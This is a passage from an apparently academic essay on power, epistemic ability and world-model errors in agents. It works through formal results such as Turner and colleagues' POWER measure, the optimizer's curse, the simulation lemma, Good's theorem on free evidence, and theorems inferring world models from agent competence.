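Peter Morriss, a theorist of political power, distinguished *non-epistemic* ability from *epistemic* ability. The robot has the non-epistemic ability to open the safe because it can perform an action that would open it. It lacks the epistemic ability because it doesn't know which action that is. Morriss also distinguished ability from "ableness", which also depends on a person's present circumstances. Dowding calls this distinction important. A safecracker in a prison cell still has the ability to open safes, but isn't able to open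 one there. The robot, by contrast, has a safe in front of it but doesn't know the code.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. This helps explain why the safe example seems puzzling. "Entering 407192" and "opening the safe" describe the same movement of the robot's arm, but the robot can set out to do only the first.

Logicians have made the contrast precise. *Doing Without Action Types* (2021) distinguishes causal ability, where one of an agent's actions guarantees a result, from epistemic ability, where the standard analysis also requires the agent to know of a type of action that guarantees it. Horty and Pacuit had added action types to the logic of "seeing to it that" something is the case to express epistemic ability. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025) observes that an agent can know *that*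 it can guarantee a result without knowing *how*. The robot is in this position, since it knows that some code will work but not which one.

Alternating-time temporal logic, which expresses what agents have a strategy to achieve, offers several ways to tighten the requirement. The loosest allows the strategy "enter whatever the code is", which the robot can't follow. To exclude such strategies, logicians require a strategy to be *uniform*, which *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines as acting the same way after any two histories that the agent can't tell apart.

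A uniform strategy isn't enough, because the agent may not know that it works. "Enter 407192" is uniform and happens to work. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls this "objective" ability, because the strategy has to succeed only from the actual state. "Subjective" ability requires one strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible, as when a card player looks for a line of play that wins against any hand the opponents might hold. The robot has no strategy that works for all million possible codes. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) similarly distinguishes knowing that some strategy wins from knowing that a particular strategy wins.

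Subjective ability comes close to guaranteeing success, but it is very strict. An agent that knows the code still lacks it if the keypad fails once in a thousand tries. Agents in these models can be ignorant but not mistaken. The Hennessy-Milner paper uses an equivalence relation to represent which states an agent can't tell apart, so the agent always considers the actual state possible, which excludes a robot that is certain of the wrong code.

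It doesn't fit the formal definitions of power either. Turner and colleagues compute the optimal value from the environment's real probabilities and assume that the agent follows a policy that achieves it. Tarsney can represent ignorance by treating the code as a chance event, with each entry having a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and learning the code as a step that widens the range of lotteries. His agent then picks the best lottery according to the probabilities in the tree. If those are the real probabilities, the tree doesn't show that the robot will enter 123456. If they are the robot's own, the tree includes the lottery "gold for certain", which the robot can't get by entering 123456.

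### Usable power

Turner and colleagues take a first step beyond this in an appendix. They point out that anyone could in principle pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that people therefore have the power to win. They introduce a function, *pol*, that takes a reward function and returns roughly the best policy the agent knows about, and they recalculate POWER using that policy instead of the optimal one.

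Their example resembles a safe with an enormous number of combinations. An agent starts where it can go to a left or a right junction. At the left junction, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The right junction leads to three final states, but two of them each require one specific action out of $10^{10^{10}}$, and all the other actions lead to the third. Suppose the agent cares only about the long run and rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, as before. With optimal policies, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, since the largest of three such numbers averages 3/4. An agent that has explored at random will almost certainly not have found the two rare actions. For this agent, the left junction is still worth 2/3 but the right one only 1/2, so the position with more options gives it less power.

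The function *pol* can return any policy, including a bad one, but Turner and colleagues use it to illustrate ignorance and don't say where the policy comes from. To study false beliefs it helps to derive the policy from the agent's world model. Let $\hat M$ be that model, and let $\hat\pi_R$ be the policy that looks best for the reward function $R$ when the agent plans with $\hat M$. Its *usable power* is

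$$\mathrm{UP}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma;\hat M)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^{\hat\pi_R}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

where $V^{\hat\pi_R}_R$ is the value that the policy earns in the *real* environment. The agent's beliefs determine what it does, and the facts determine what it gets. (The name and notation are this report's own, but the idea is a special case of the one in Turner and colleagues' appendix.)

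Since no policy earns more than the optimal one, usable power is never greater than POWER. The two are equal if the model is correct, or if its errors don't affect which policy looks best. In the free pair of rooms, a robot with a correct model has a usable power of 2/3. If the robot's model swaps the controls for "stay" and "move" and the robot never finds out, it always ends up in the worse room, and its usable power is 1/3. That is less than the 1/2 it would get in the dead end.

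The formula is about world models, so it takes each goal as given, whether or not the goal is worth achieving. It also assumes the model stays fixed. If the robot noticed after one step that its controls were reversed, it would lose very little. To account for this kind of learning, the calculation would have to let the policy depend on what the agent has seen.

Averaging over goals can make usable power misleading, just as it can with POWER. An agent may have an excellent model of the few things that matter to its own objective and a very poor model of everything else. Its usable power would be low, yet it might fully achieve that objective. When the objective is known, the relevant measure is the actual value of the agent's policy for that objective.

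### Intelligence as a name for power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes running into the same difficulty when asked to define intelligence. He defined it as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By this definition, Stalin might be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel grants that such people are competent and clever, but concludes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

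Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. How well an agent achieves its goals depends on its world model, its planning and its available means, so a definition based only on results doesn't distinguish a brilliant agent with few means from a dull one with many. Bostrom's narrower definition of intelligence avoids this problem because it excludes available means.

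A defender of Patel's original definition could repair it by holding the means fixed. If two rulers have the same office, staff and budget, and one of them regularly gets more of what he wants, he probably has the better judgement. In the formula for usable power, this means keeping the environment and the state $s$ the same and changing only the model $\hat M$. Keeping the model and changing the state instead shows what a stronger position would do for an agent with its existing beliefs.

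## How a wrong world model can make extra options harmful

A stronger position usually gives an agent more to choose from, and, as Tarsney's result on inclusion implies, an agent with correct probabilities never loses by that. If new acts enlarge its set of options from $S$ to $T$, then

$$\max_{a\in T} EU(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in S} EU(a)$$

This assumes that the agent will go on maximising its expected utility once it has the new acts.

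An agent with a wrong world model tries to choose the best act but misjudges what acts are worth. Let $\hat U(a)$ be the value it predicts for an act $a$, and $U(a)$ the act's actual average value. The agent picks the act with the highest $\hat U$, so extra options can't lower the predicted value of its choice, but they can lower the actual value if a new act has a higher $\hat U$ and a lower $U$ than the act it would otherwise have picked.

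Let $e(a)=\hat U(a)-U(a)$ be the amount by which the agent overrates an act. Suppose it would have taken $a$, but a new act $b$ looks better. Switching changes its result by

$$U(b)-U(a)=\big[\hat U(b)-\hat U(a)\big]-\big[e(b)-e(a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the gain the agent expects. The new option therefore hurts exactly when the agent overrates $b$ more than $a$ and the difference is bigger than that expected gain. The stream agent expects to gain 98 − 90 = 8 by sending the water down the stream. It overrates the stream by 38 and rates the canal correctly, so the actual change is 8 − 38 = −30, a drop from 90 to 60. If it had also overrated the canal by 38, it would have been wrong about both routes but would have stayed with the canal.

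The stream agent mistakenly estimates that controlling the fork is worth 8 units of water, so it would also give up 7 units to get the gate and then lose another 30 by using it.

### A hundred worthless options

A single bad option can clearly cause harm if the agent badly misjudges its value. Having many options can also cause harm when the agent misjudges each one only modestly, even if it has no tendency to overrate them.

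Suppose an agent has one familiar option worth 10, which it estimates correctly, and $k$ unfamiliar options worth 0 each. Its estimates of the unfamiliar options are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The agent takes the option with the highest estimate. An unfamiliar option looks better than the familiar one only if its error exceeds two standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.023. The agent keeps to the familiar option if none of the $k$ errors is that large, so its average result is about $10\times 0.977^k$.

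| Unfamiliar options | Average estimate of the option it takes | Average real result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 30 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.0 |

With a hundred extra options, the agent expects a higher payoff than it did with fewer, but on average it gets a tenth of what it got before. This happens even though none of the new options is dangerous and the original one is still available. If some of the unfamiliar options were disastrous instead of worthless, the average payoff could be negative.

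Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its error is favourable. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, quotes a textbook calculation for options that are all equally good. The average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error with three options, and about two standard deviations with thirty.

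Disappointment isn't the same as a bad choice. If all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but couldn't have chosen better. The curse also weakens as the real differences between options grow. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations these figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper had put the first disappointment at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation. Its readers were presumably disappointed on average.)

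Companies that run many experiments have the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises at Meta, where teams test product changes on randomly chosen users and launch the ones that do well. The estimated effects of the launched changes are often too high, especially when the experiments are too small to measure effects precisely.

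### Discounting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's repair is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what one knew about such options beforehand. Suppose the true values of unfamiliar options are normally distributed around $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. An agent that sees an estimate $V$ should then expect

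$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-m)$$

The less reliable the estimate, the closer this stays to $m$.

Suppose the agent in the example believes that unfamiliar options are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Its errors have the same standard deviation, so it halves every estimate. A worthless option now needs an estimate above 20 to beat the familiar one, which takes an error of four standard deviations. With a hundred such options, the agent averages 9.97 instead of 1.0. It does this well even though its belief about the options is too generous, since they are all worth exactly 0.

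The discount works less well if the agent underestimates its own errors. Suppose it thinks they have a standard deviation of 1 when the real figure is still 5. It then takes only about 4% off each estimate and averages 1.5, which is hardly better than an agent that ignores its errors.

The example also understates the value of extra options, because it makes all of them worthless. Suppose instead that their true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that takes its estimates at face value then averages 8.3 with ten unfamiliar options and 8.9 with a hundred, but 11.5 with a thousand. Among a thousand options, one or two are likely to be worth 15 or more, and the estimates are accurate enough to make searching worthwhile. The agent that halves its estimates averages 10.0, 10.2 and 11.5 in the same three cases. Having more options never lowers its average, because its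 probabilities are now correct, including those about its own errors, and so the opening inequality applies to it again.

So having many options doesn't necessarily harm even a naive agent. But these figures depend on the errors being independent. If one false belief makes a thousand options look good at once, as a wrong map might, there is no reason to expect the best-looking one to be good.

A commenter on the forum post points out that discounting usually lowers expectations without changing the choice. That is right when the agent has the same prior beliefs about all the options and its estimates are equally reliable, since the formula then keeps the options in the same order. Discounting changes the decision when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as in the example. Another commenter doubts that there is an obvious prior to use. This is a more serious worry, because an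 agent with a wrong world model may well have a wrong idea of what unfamiliar options are usually worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast for the chosen option or a small loss from choosing wrongly.

### Small errors over many steps

In a plan with many steps, a small error in the world model has many chances to affect the outcome. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains and sharpens it.

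The setting is a Markov decision process with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and a discount rate $\gamma$. The agent knows the rewards, but its model gets the probabilities of the next state slightly wrong. The model's error for a given state and action is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities over all possible next states, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest such error for any state and action. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the model misplaces at most 0.05% of the probability at each step, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

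For any fixed policy, the lemma limits the gap between the value the model predicts and the real value to

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, which is 10 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. It appears twice because a longer horizon means more steps at which events can depart from the model, and more reward left to lose once they have.

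An agent that plans with its model can lose twice this much. It may underrate the best policy by the full amount and overrate the policy it picks by the full amount, so that the worse one looks at least as good. Its loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The largest possible value is $1/(1-\gamma)$, from a reward of 1 at every step. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit on the loss is 0.09 out of 10 (0.9%) for $\gamma=0.9$ and 9.9 out of 100 (9.9%) for $\gamma=0.99$. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but looking ten times as far ahead makes the limit on the loss eleven times as large a share of the maximum value. For $\gamma=0.999$ the limit is 99.9%, which is almost no guarantee.

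Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons. Its proof lets the model misplace more probability at every step without limit, so the total can exceed 100%. Their bound accounts for how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap. Doubling it for a planning agent gives 0.90%, 9.4% and 67% for the three discount rates, so the accumulation is still severe.

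A two-state example proves that the bound for a single policy can't be improved. The agent collects 1 at every step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. Suppose its model predicts that it will stay in the first state forever, but it actually has a 0.0005 probability of slipping into the second at each step. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the agent expects a discounted total of 100 but gets about 95.3 on average.

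These are worst cases, because errors about things an agent's plans never involve do it no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accounts for this with a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Small errors about rewards also do less damage than small errors about what happens next, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. Reward errors don't push the agent off course at later steps, so the loss they can cause grows only in proportion to the horizon.

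Power can raise $\varepsilon$, because the worst-case limit must cover every action the agent can take. An agent that has just gained control of unfamiliar machinery must plan with the parts of its model that it has tested least. Power also lets it start longer plans. But the lemma makes the large assumption that the agent never revises its model, even though it can observe what happens.

### Trials, reserves and free information

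The hundred worthless options do much less harm if the agent can choose again in each of 50 periods. Trying an option for one period reveals its true value. On average, about 2.3 of the worthless options look better than the familiar one. The agent tries these one after another, earning nothing, and then returns to the familiar option for good. It averages 9.5 per period, compared with 1.0 if it had to keep its first choice. The agent starts with equally bad estimates in both cases, so the entire difference comes from being able to go back.

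This requires the agent to survive the worthless periods. Suppose its reserves cover two of them and a third would ruin it. More than two worthless options will look attractive about 40% of the time, so it will be ruined about that often. With reserves for five, it will be ruined about 3% of the time. Larger reserves are a form of power, and here they help the agent only because it makes mistakes.

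The agent could also investigate before it acts. The standard argument for doing so is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, an agent never expects to do worse by making an observation before it chooses, provided it gives up nothing to make the observation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) gives the proof and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

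In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6, and without a forecast the walker does best by taking the umbrella, which is worth 5. A free and perfectly accurate forecast raises the average to 7. With probability 0.6 it predicts rain, and the walker takes the umbrella and gets 5. With probability 0.4 it predicts dry weather, and the walker leaves the umbrella and gets 10.

The general proof needs little more. Let $f(j,k)$ be the contribution that act $j$ makes to expected utility in the cases where the observation has result $k$. An agent that observes first can pick the best act separately for each result, while one that doesn't observe must pick one act for all of them:

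$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)\;\ge\;\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that chooses separately for each observation could still choose the same act every time. The left side is larger unless one act is best for every possible observation.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its probabilities in the standard way, and that the observation is free and doesn't itself affect how the acts turn out. Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that without such assumptions the conclusion is plainly false. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that puts the chance of rain somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 without settling on a single number.

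The theorem concerns what the agent *expects*, which is an important qualification if the agent is mistaken. Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains two arguments that show the difference. One shows that a better-informed gambler really wins at least as much, but it assumes that the gambler's probabilities match the actual frequencies of the events. The other drops this assumption and shows only that the gambler's own expected winnings are at least as high.

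Suppose the walker trusts a forecast that is unrelated to the weather. It predicts rain on a random 60% of days and dry weather on the rest. When it predicts rain, the walker takes the umbrella and gets 5. When it predicts dry weather, the walker leaves the umbrella behind and gets 4 on average, because it still rains 60% of the time. The overall average is 4.6. The walker expected 7, and would have got 5 by ignoring the forecast and always taking the umbrella.

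### When experience doesn't correct the mistake

Trial and error doesn't help when the first error can't be undone. The locked safe jams after one wrong code, and the stream agent can't recover the spring meltwater once it has run into the river. Even when disasters are rare, the risk adds up over repeated trials. If one in ten of the worthless options would destroy the agent that tried it, the agent with 50 periods would be destroyed about 20% of the time, although it tries only two or three options on average. An agent that controls more things can usually take more irreversible actions, and if it misjudges consequences, it may also misjudge which ones it can undo.

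Other mistakes survive any amount of experience. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who is certain of one false thing, that his ability is higher than it really is, and who reasons correctly about everything else. He repeatedly chooses an action and observes the output, which depends on his ability, on some outside condition that he doesn't know, and on chance. Their main example is

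$$\text{output}=a+\varphi-L(e-\varphi)+\text{noise}$$

where $a$ is his ability, $\varphi$ the outside condition, $e$ his action, and $L$ the loss from failing to match the action to the condition. He might be a policymaker who is trying to fit drug laws to the scale of the problem.

In a simplified version, suppose his true ability and the true condition are both 0, but he is sure that his ability is 1. He loses 0.8 for each unit of mismatch between his action and the condition. He starts with the correct action, 0.

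Suppose first that somebody else holds his action at 0. He expects an average output of 1 and gets 0. Since he won't doubt his ability, he concludes that the condition is worse than he thought, at −0.56. (If that were true, the condition would lower his output by 0.56 and the mismatch would lower it by 0.44, which would explain the total shortfall of 1.) This belief is false but harmless, because he can't act on it.

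If he can choose his action, he moves it to −0.56 to match what he believes the condition to be. This creates a real mismatch and lowers output to −0.44, when he expected 0.44. He concludes that the condition is even worse, about −1.05, adjusts his action again, and so on. He settles at −5, where he expects an output of −4 and gets it, so an overestimate of 1 has lowered his output by 4.

Heidhues and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases. If a person starts close enough to the best action, being free to adjust his action leaves him with more mistaken beliefs and worse results in the long run than having no choice. The effect is stronger when getting the action right matters more. In the example, if each unit of mismatch lowered his result by 0.9 instead of 0.8, he would end up at −10 and lose 9.

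Once he settles, his average output matches his prediction, so he has no reason to suspect that he is wrong. Heidhues and colleagues show that his beliefs would even pass a statistical test comparing the pattern of random variation he sees with the pattern he expects, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help him.

The result holds only if the person overrates his ability. If he were certain that his ability was −1, his first pleasant surprise would lead him to overrate the condition, but the resulting losses would make him lower his estimate. In the simplified version he would settle at 0.56 and lose only 0.44. The best action must also depend on ability much less than on the outside condition, or in the opposite direction. If only the total of the two matters, as when a team's output depends on its members' combined ability, he underrates the others by exactly as much as he overrates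 himself and chooses correctly.

In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested the theory with 171 people, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. They took an IQ test and estimated how well they had done compared with others. Participants then had four guesses at a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a value that depended on the hidden number, on their relative IQ score and, in one group, on the guess itself. Tables showed which combinations of hidden number and relative score fitted that value.

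In the group whose guesses affected the feedback, overconfident people became more wrong about the hidden number over time, and the most overconfident made the largest errors. People with an accurate view of their score found the number immediately. The effect was smaller than the theory predicts because some people revised their view of their score. The share with an accurate view rose from 7.6% to 25%, though almost 80% of the overconfident people stayed overconfident.

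Another 155 people did the same task with someone else's test score instead of their own, and the overconfident ones erred much less. Pride seems to account for part of the effect. An agent without pride might therefore do better, but only if it can revise the belief. Heidhues and colleagues stress that $a$ could stand for anything a person is persistently too optimistic about, such as his country or the policy tools he uses. An agent whose world model can't represent the truth is in the same position as the man who won't doubt his ability.

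### When power helps a mistaken agent

If an agent with a wrong world model can't learn, an increase in power helps it when the new acts it takes are really better than the ones it gives up. Even with estimates as poor as those in the hundred-option example, an agent would gain a lot from a single new option worth 20, because it would recognise that option as better than the familiar one worth 10 about 98% of the time. The harm comes from options that are poor but hard to judge, particularly when there are many of them or when one false belief affects the agent's estimates of them all.

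An agent can refuse most of the bad options if it knows roughly how unreliable its estimates are, even if it doesn't know which of its beliefs are false.

If the agent can learn, more power can help it even when its first use of that power is a mistake. The agent must be able to undo the mistake or at least withstand it, work out from its observations what went wrong, and have enough time left to benefit from what it learns. The overconfident policymaker has plenty of time and can reverse every decision, yet he never recovers, because he attributes every disappointment to the wrong cause.

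Some kinds of power meet these conditions more easily than others. Money in reserve, spare equipment and better measuring instruments mostly let an agent survive its errors or notice them, whereas a new gate on the river gives it a new way to be wrong. The stream agent would do better to spend its 7 units of water on a survey of the stream, if it could doubt its map. But it is certain where the water goes, so it expects to learn nothing from a survey and has no reason to do one.

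## How wrong a capable agent's world model can be

An agent with as many false beliefs as the stream agent would fail at too many ordinary tasks to count as capable. Success at a wide range of tasks is therefore evidence that an agent's world model is accurate. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems about how accurate an agent's model must be, given how well the agent performs. These theorems are a good reason to expect very capable agents to be right about most of what their tasks depend on. But they hold only under certain conditions, and some striking failures of real systems happened where those conditions weren't met.

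### Choosing well when circumstances change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision with limited information, such as a doctor judging which patients are most at risk. The environment consists of variables that affect one another. A *causal model* records which ones affect which, and how strongly, so it predicts what will happen if someone interferes with one of them. The agent's *regret* is how much less expected utility it gets than the best possible policy would.

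They assume that the agent's regret stays low across a large set of changes to the environment. These changes include holding any variable at a chosen value, shifting it by a fixed amount, or doing either with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred but has not practiced under the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment.

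If the agent chooses perfectly after every such change, an observer who sees only its decisions can reconstruct the correct causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find a low-regret policy for any objective defined on the same variables. An accurate model would therefore be as useful to the gauge agent as to the town.

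The proof works by finding the point at which a change in circumstances changes the decision. The walker in the umbrella example, with utilities of 5, 0 and 10, should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. Suppose the true chance today is 0.3, and an experimenter announces that a machine will force rain with probability $q$. The chance of rain becomes $q+0.3(1-q)$, which passes one half at $q=2/7$, or about 0.29. If the walker switches to taking the umbrella at that point, the experimenter can work backwards to 0.3. A walker who thought the natural chance was 0.1 wouldn't switch until $q$ reached 0.44, and would choose wrongly for every value in between.

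Other changes show whether an agent has learned what causes what. If someone moves a barometer's needle to "rain", a walker who has learned only that low readings and rain go together will carry an umbrella on a fine day. A walker who chooses correctly both with and without such tampering must have learned, in some form, that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

The theorem doesn't cover a few finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to it, so its choices carry no information about that variable. A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment that determine the agent's utility, just as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the weather. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this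 restriction, but for now the theorem doesn't apply to an agent that changes those parts of its environment, such as by opening gates.

### Achieving many goals in one environment

A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, never acts at random, and can eventually get from any state to any other.

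A goal in their sense is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of achieving it is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the highest possible chance.

When an agent can meet a goal in either of two ways, the one it tries first shows which it expects is more likely to work. Suppose a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot usually succeeds at such tasks, its choice is also evidence of which option really is more likely to work.

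The proof uses a long series of such choices about a single action. Suppose a sluice gate opens on 70% of attempts, and the agent will try it ten times. Before starting, the agent must choose as its goal either that the gate opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. The table compares an agent that knows the true rate with one that believes it is 40%.

| $r$ | Chance of "at most $r$" | Chance of "more than $r$" | Correct agent commits to | Mistaken agent commits to |
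|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 99% | more | more |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | more | at most |
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more | at most |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more | at most |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most | at most |

The correct agent changes its choice at $r=7$. From this, an observer can infer that the gate's reliability is between about 65% and 74%, and with a hundred attempts the range would narrow to about one percentage point. The mistaken agent changes its choice at $r=4$, so between those two values it makes the worse choice. At $r=5$ it succeeds 15% of the time when it could have succeeded 85% of the time. An agent with a low failure rate on all these goals can't be that wrong about the gate.

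Let $P$ be the real probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat P$ the estimate that an observer reconstructs from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With a failure rate of 10%, the world model's error on an event with a 50% chance is at most about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. Depth matters more than the failure rate. At the same depth, an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent has an error limit only three times as high.

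For rare events, however, the limit on the model's error can exceed the probability itself. If the real probability is 0.0005, the limit at depth 1,000 is about 0.001, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still qualify as highly competent. In the two-state example, an oversight of this size reduced the agent's reward by nearly 5%.

The theorem requires a low failure rate on every goal it uses, which real agents rarely achieve. To see whether this matters, Richens and colleagues trained an agent on data from random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals of every depth. They then reconstructed its world model from its choices and found that the model's average error was still low. The error fell as the agent learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

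They also prove that an agent needs no such model if it cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. It can always choose the gate that is most likely to open, even if it doesn't know whether that gate opens on 90% of attempts or 50%.

These results infer an accurate world model from an agent's success, so they apply only to an agent already shown to succeed. An agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions just by owning every gate in the valley. The theorem also doesn't imply that the agent *uses* the model, only that its policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues point out that one could instead assume that the agent chooses well according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether it is true or false, so someone could find out where the stream agent thinks the water goes by offering it enough bets about the stream.

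### What the tasks never test

The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other, so it does not apply to environments where mistakes can be irreversible. These include the safe that jams after one wrong code and the two-state example, in which the agent can never leave one of the states. As the previous section showed, learning by trial and error is hardest in such environments.

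*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the other conditions. It allows the agent to act at random sometimes, provided that its failure rate is below one half. An agent that knows nothing can do at least half as well as the best possible agent by flipping a coin between the two branches of every either-or goal, so meeting a weaker requirement would not show that an agent knows anything. The paper also shows that for agents that don't act at random, choices between just two sequences of subgoals are enough. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

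More surprisingly, his result holds for an agent that can't see which state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because nothing in the goals penalises delay. After committing itself at the start, the agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, and it needs to know only the odds. The goals also concern the real states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could do perfectly without knowing the underlying world at all. For example, an agent that only had to produce certain gauge readings might never have to learn anything about the water.

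*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well *on average* over a set of prediction tasks. In the basic task, the agent bets on whether something will happen. If the chance is 90%, an agent that always bets the wrong way loses 89% of the success it could have achieved. If the chance is 51%, it loses only 4%. So a good average record implies that the agent is usually right about clear cases, but implies very little about close ones.

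An agent with low average regret can also have large errors in its world model. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and the agent is asked Nayebi's questions about every combination of state, action and possible next state. An agent that is wrong about where an action leads from a given state can still easily rule out 18 of the 20 possible next states. It errs only about the state it expects to reach and the state it actually reaches. It could therefore be wrong about 20 of the 100 state-action pairs and still have an average regret of only about 2%. Whether these errors matter depends on whether the agent's actual plans pass through those 20 pairs.

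Nayebi also proves that simple bets can't show whether an agent knows how likely an outcome is. An agent that only has to say which outcome is more likely behaves the same way whether the chance is 60% or 99%. To find out what it knows about the size of the chance, one has to offer it choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. The difference matters when failure does more harm than success does good. If opening a spillway gains 1 unit of water when it works and loses 50 when it doesn't, it is worth doing at a 99% chance of success but not at 90%. An agent that reliably picks the more likely outcome might still be wrong about which of these chances it faces.

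Memory has similar limits. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. For example, the agent might work in two valleys with identical forks. In the first, as before, the canal brings the reservoir to 90 and the stream leaves it at 60. In the second, the canal still brings the reservoir to 90, but the stream reaches it and brings it to 98.

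To average within 2 units of the best result in both valleys, an agent must take the stream at most one time in fifteen in the first valley and at least three times in four in the second. Its memory must therefore differ between the two valleys by the time it reaches the fork. But an agent allowed to average 8 units below the best result can take the canal in both valleys and never learn where either stream goes. Yamin and colleagues prove more generally that a nearly optimal agent's memory must distinguish environments that require different actions at a point it can't avoid. Their argument doesn't show this for environments where the same action is good enough.

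This suggests that an agent's record may not show how well it would use new power. While somebody else keeps the fork gate turned to the canal, none of the agent's tasks depend on the stream, so it can have a perfect record whatever it believes about the stream. When the agent gets control of the gate, its record doesn't cover the choice it now has to make. New power often requires an agent to make distinctions that didn't matter before, and Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

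### Good predictions from an incoherent map

The theorems concern agents that pursue goals over many steps, but language models learn mainly by predicting what comes next in a text. A model can do this well even if its world model of what the text describes is poor. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how poor it can be in games, logic puzzles and navigation. In each domain, the true world model is a finite automaton, a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them.

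Their measures draw on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about such systems under which two sequences of moves count as reaching the same state if and only if the same continuations are possible after both. In a city, routes that end at the same corner must leave the same onward turns open, while routes that end at corners with different exits must at some point allow different turns. A model could nearly always suggest a legal next turn but still treat one corner as two places, depending on how the driver got there.

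Vafa and colleagues studied models that did well on existing tests of world models, but found with new measures that the models' implicit maps were much less coherent than they had seemed. Such models could also fail at tasks only subtly different from the ones they handled well.

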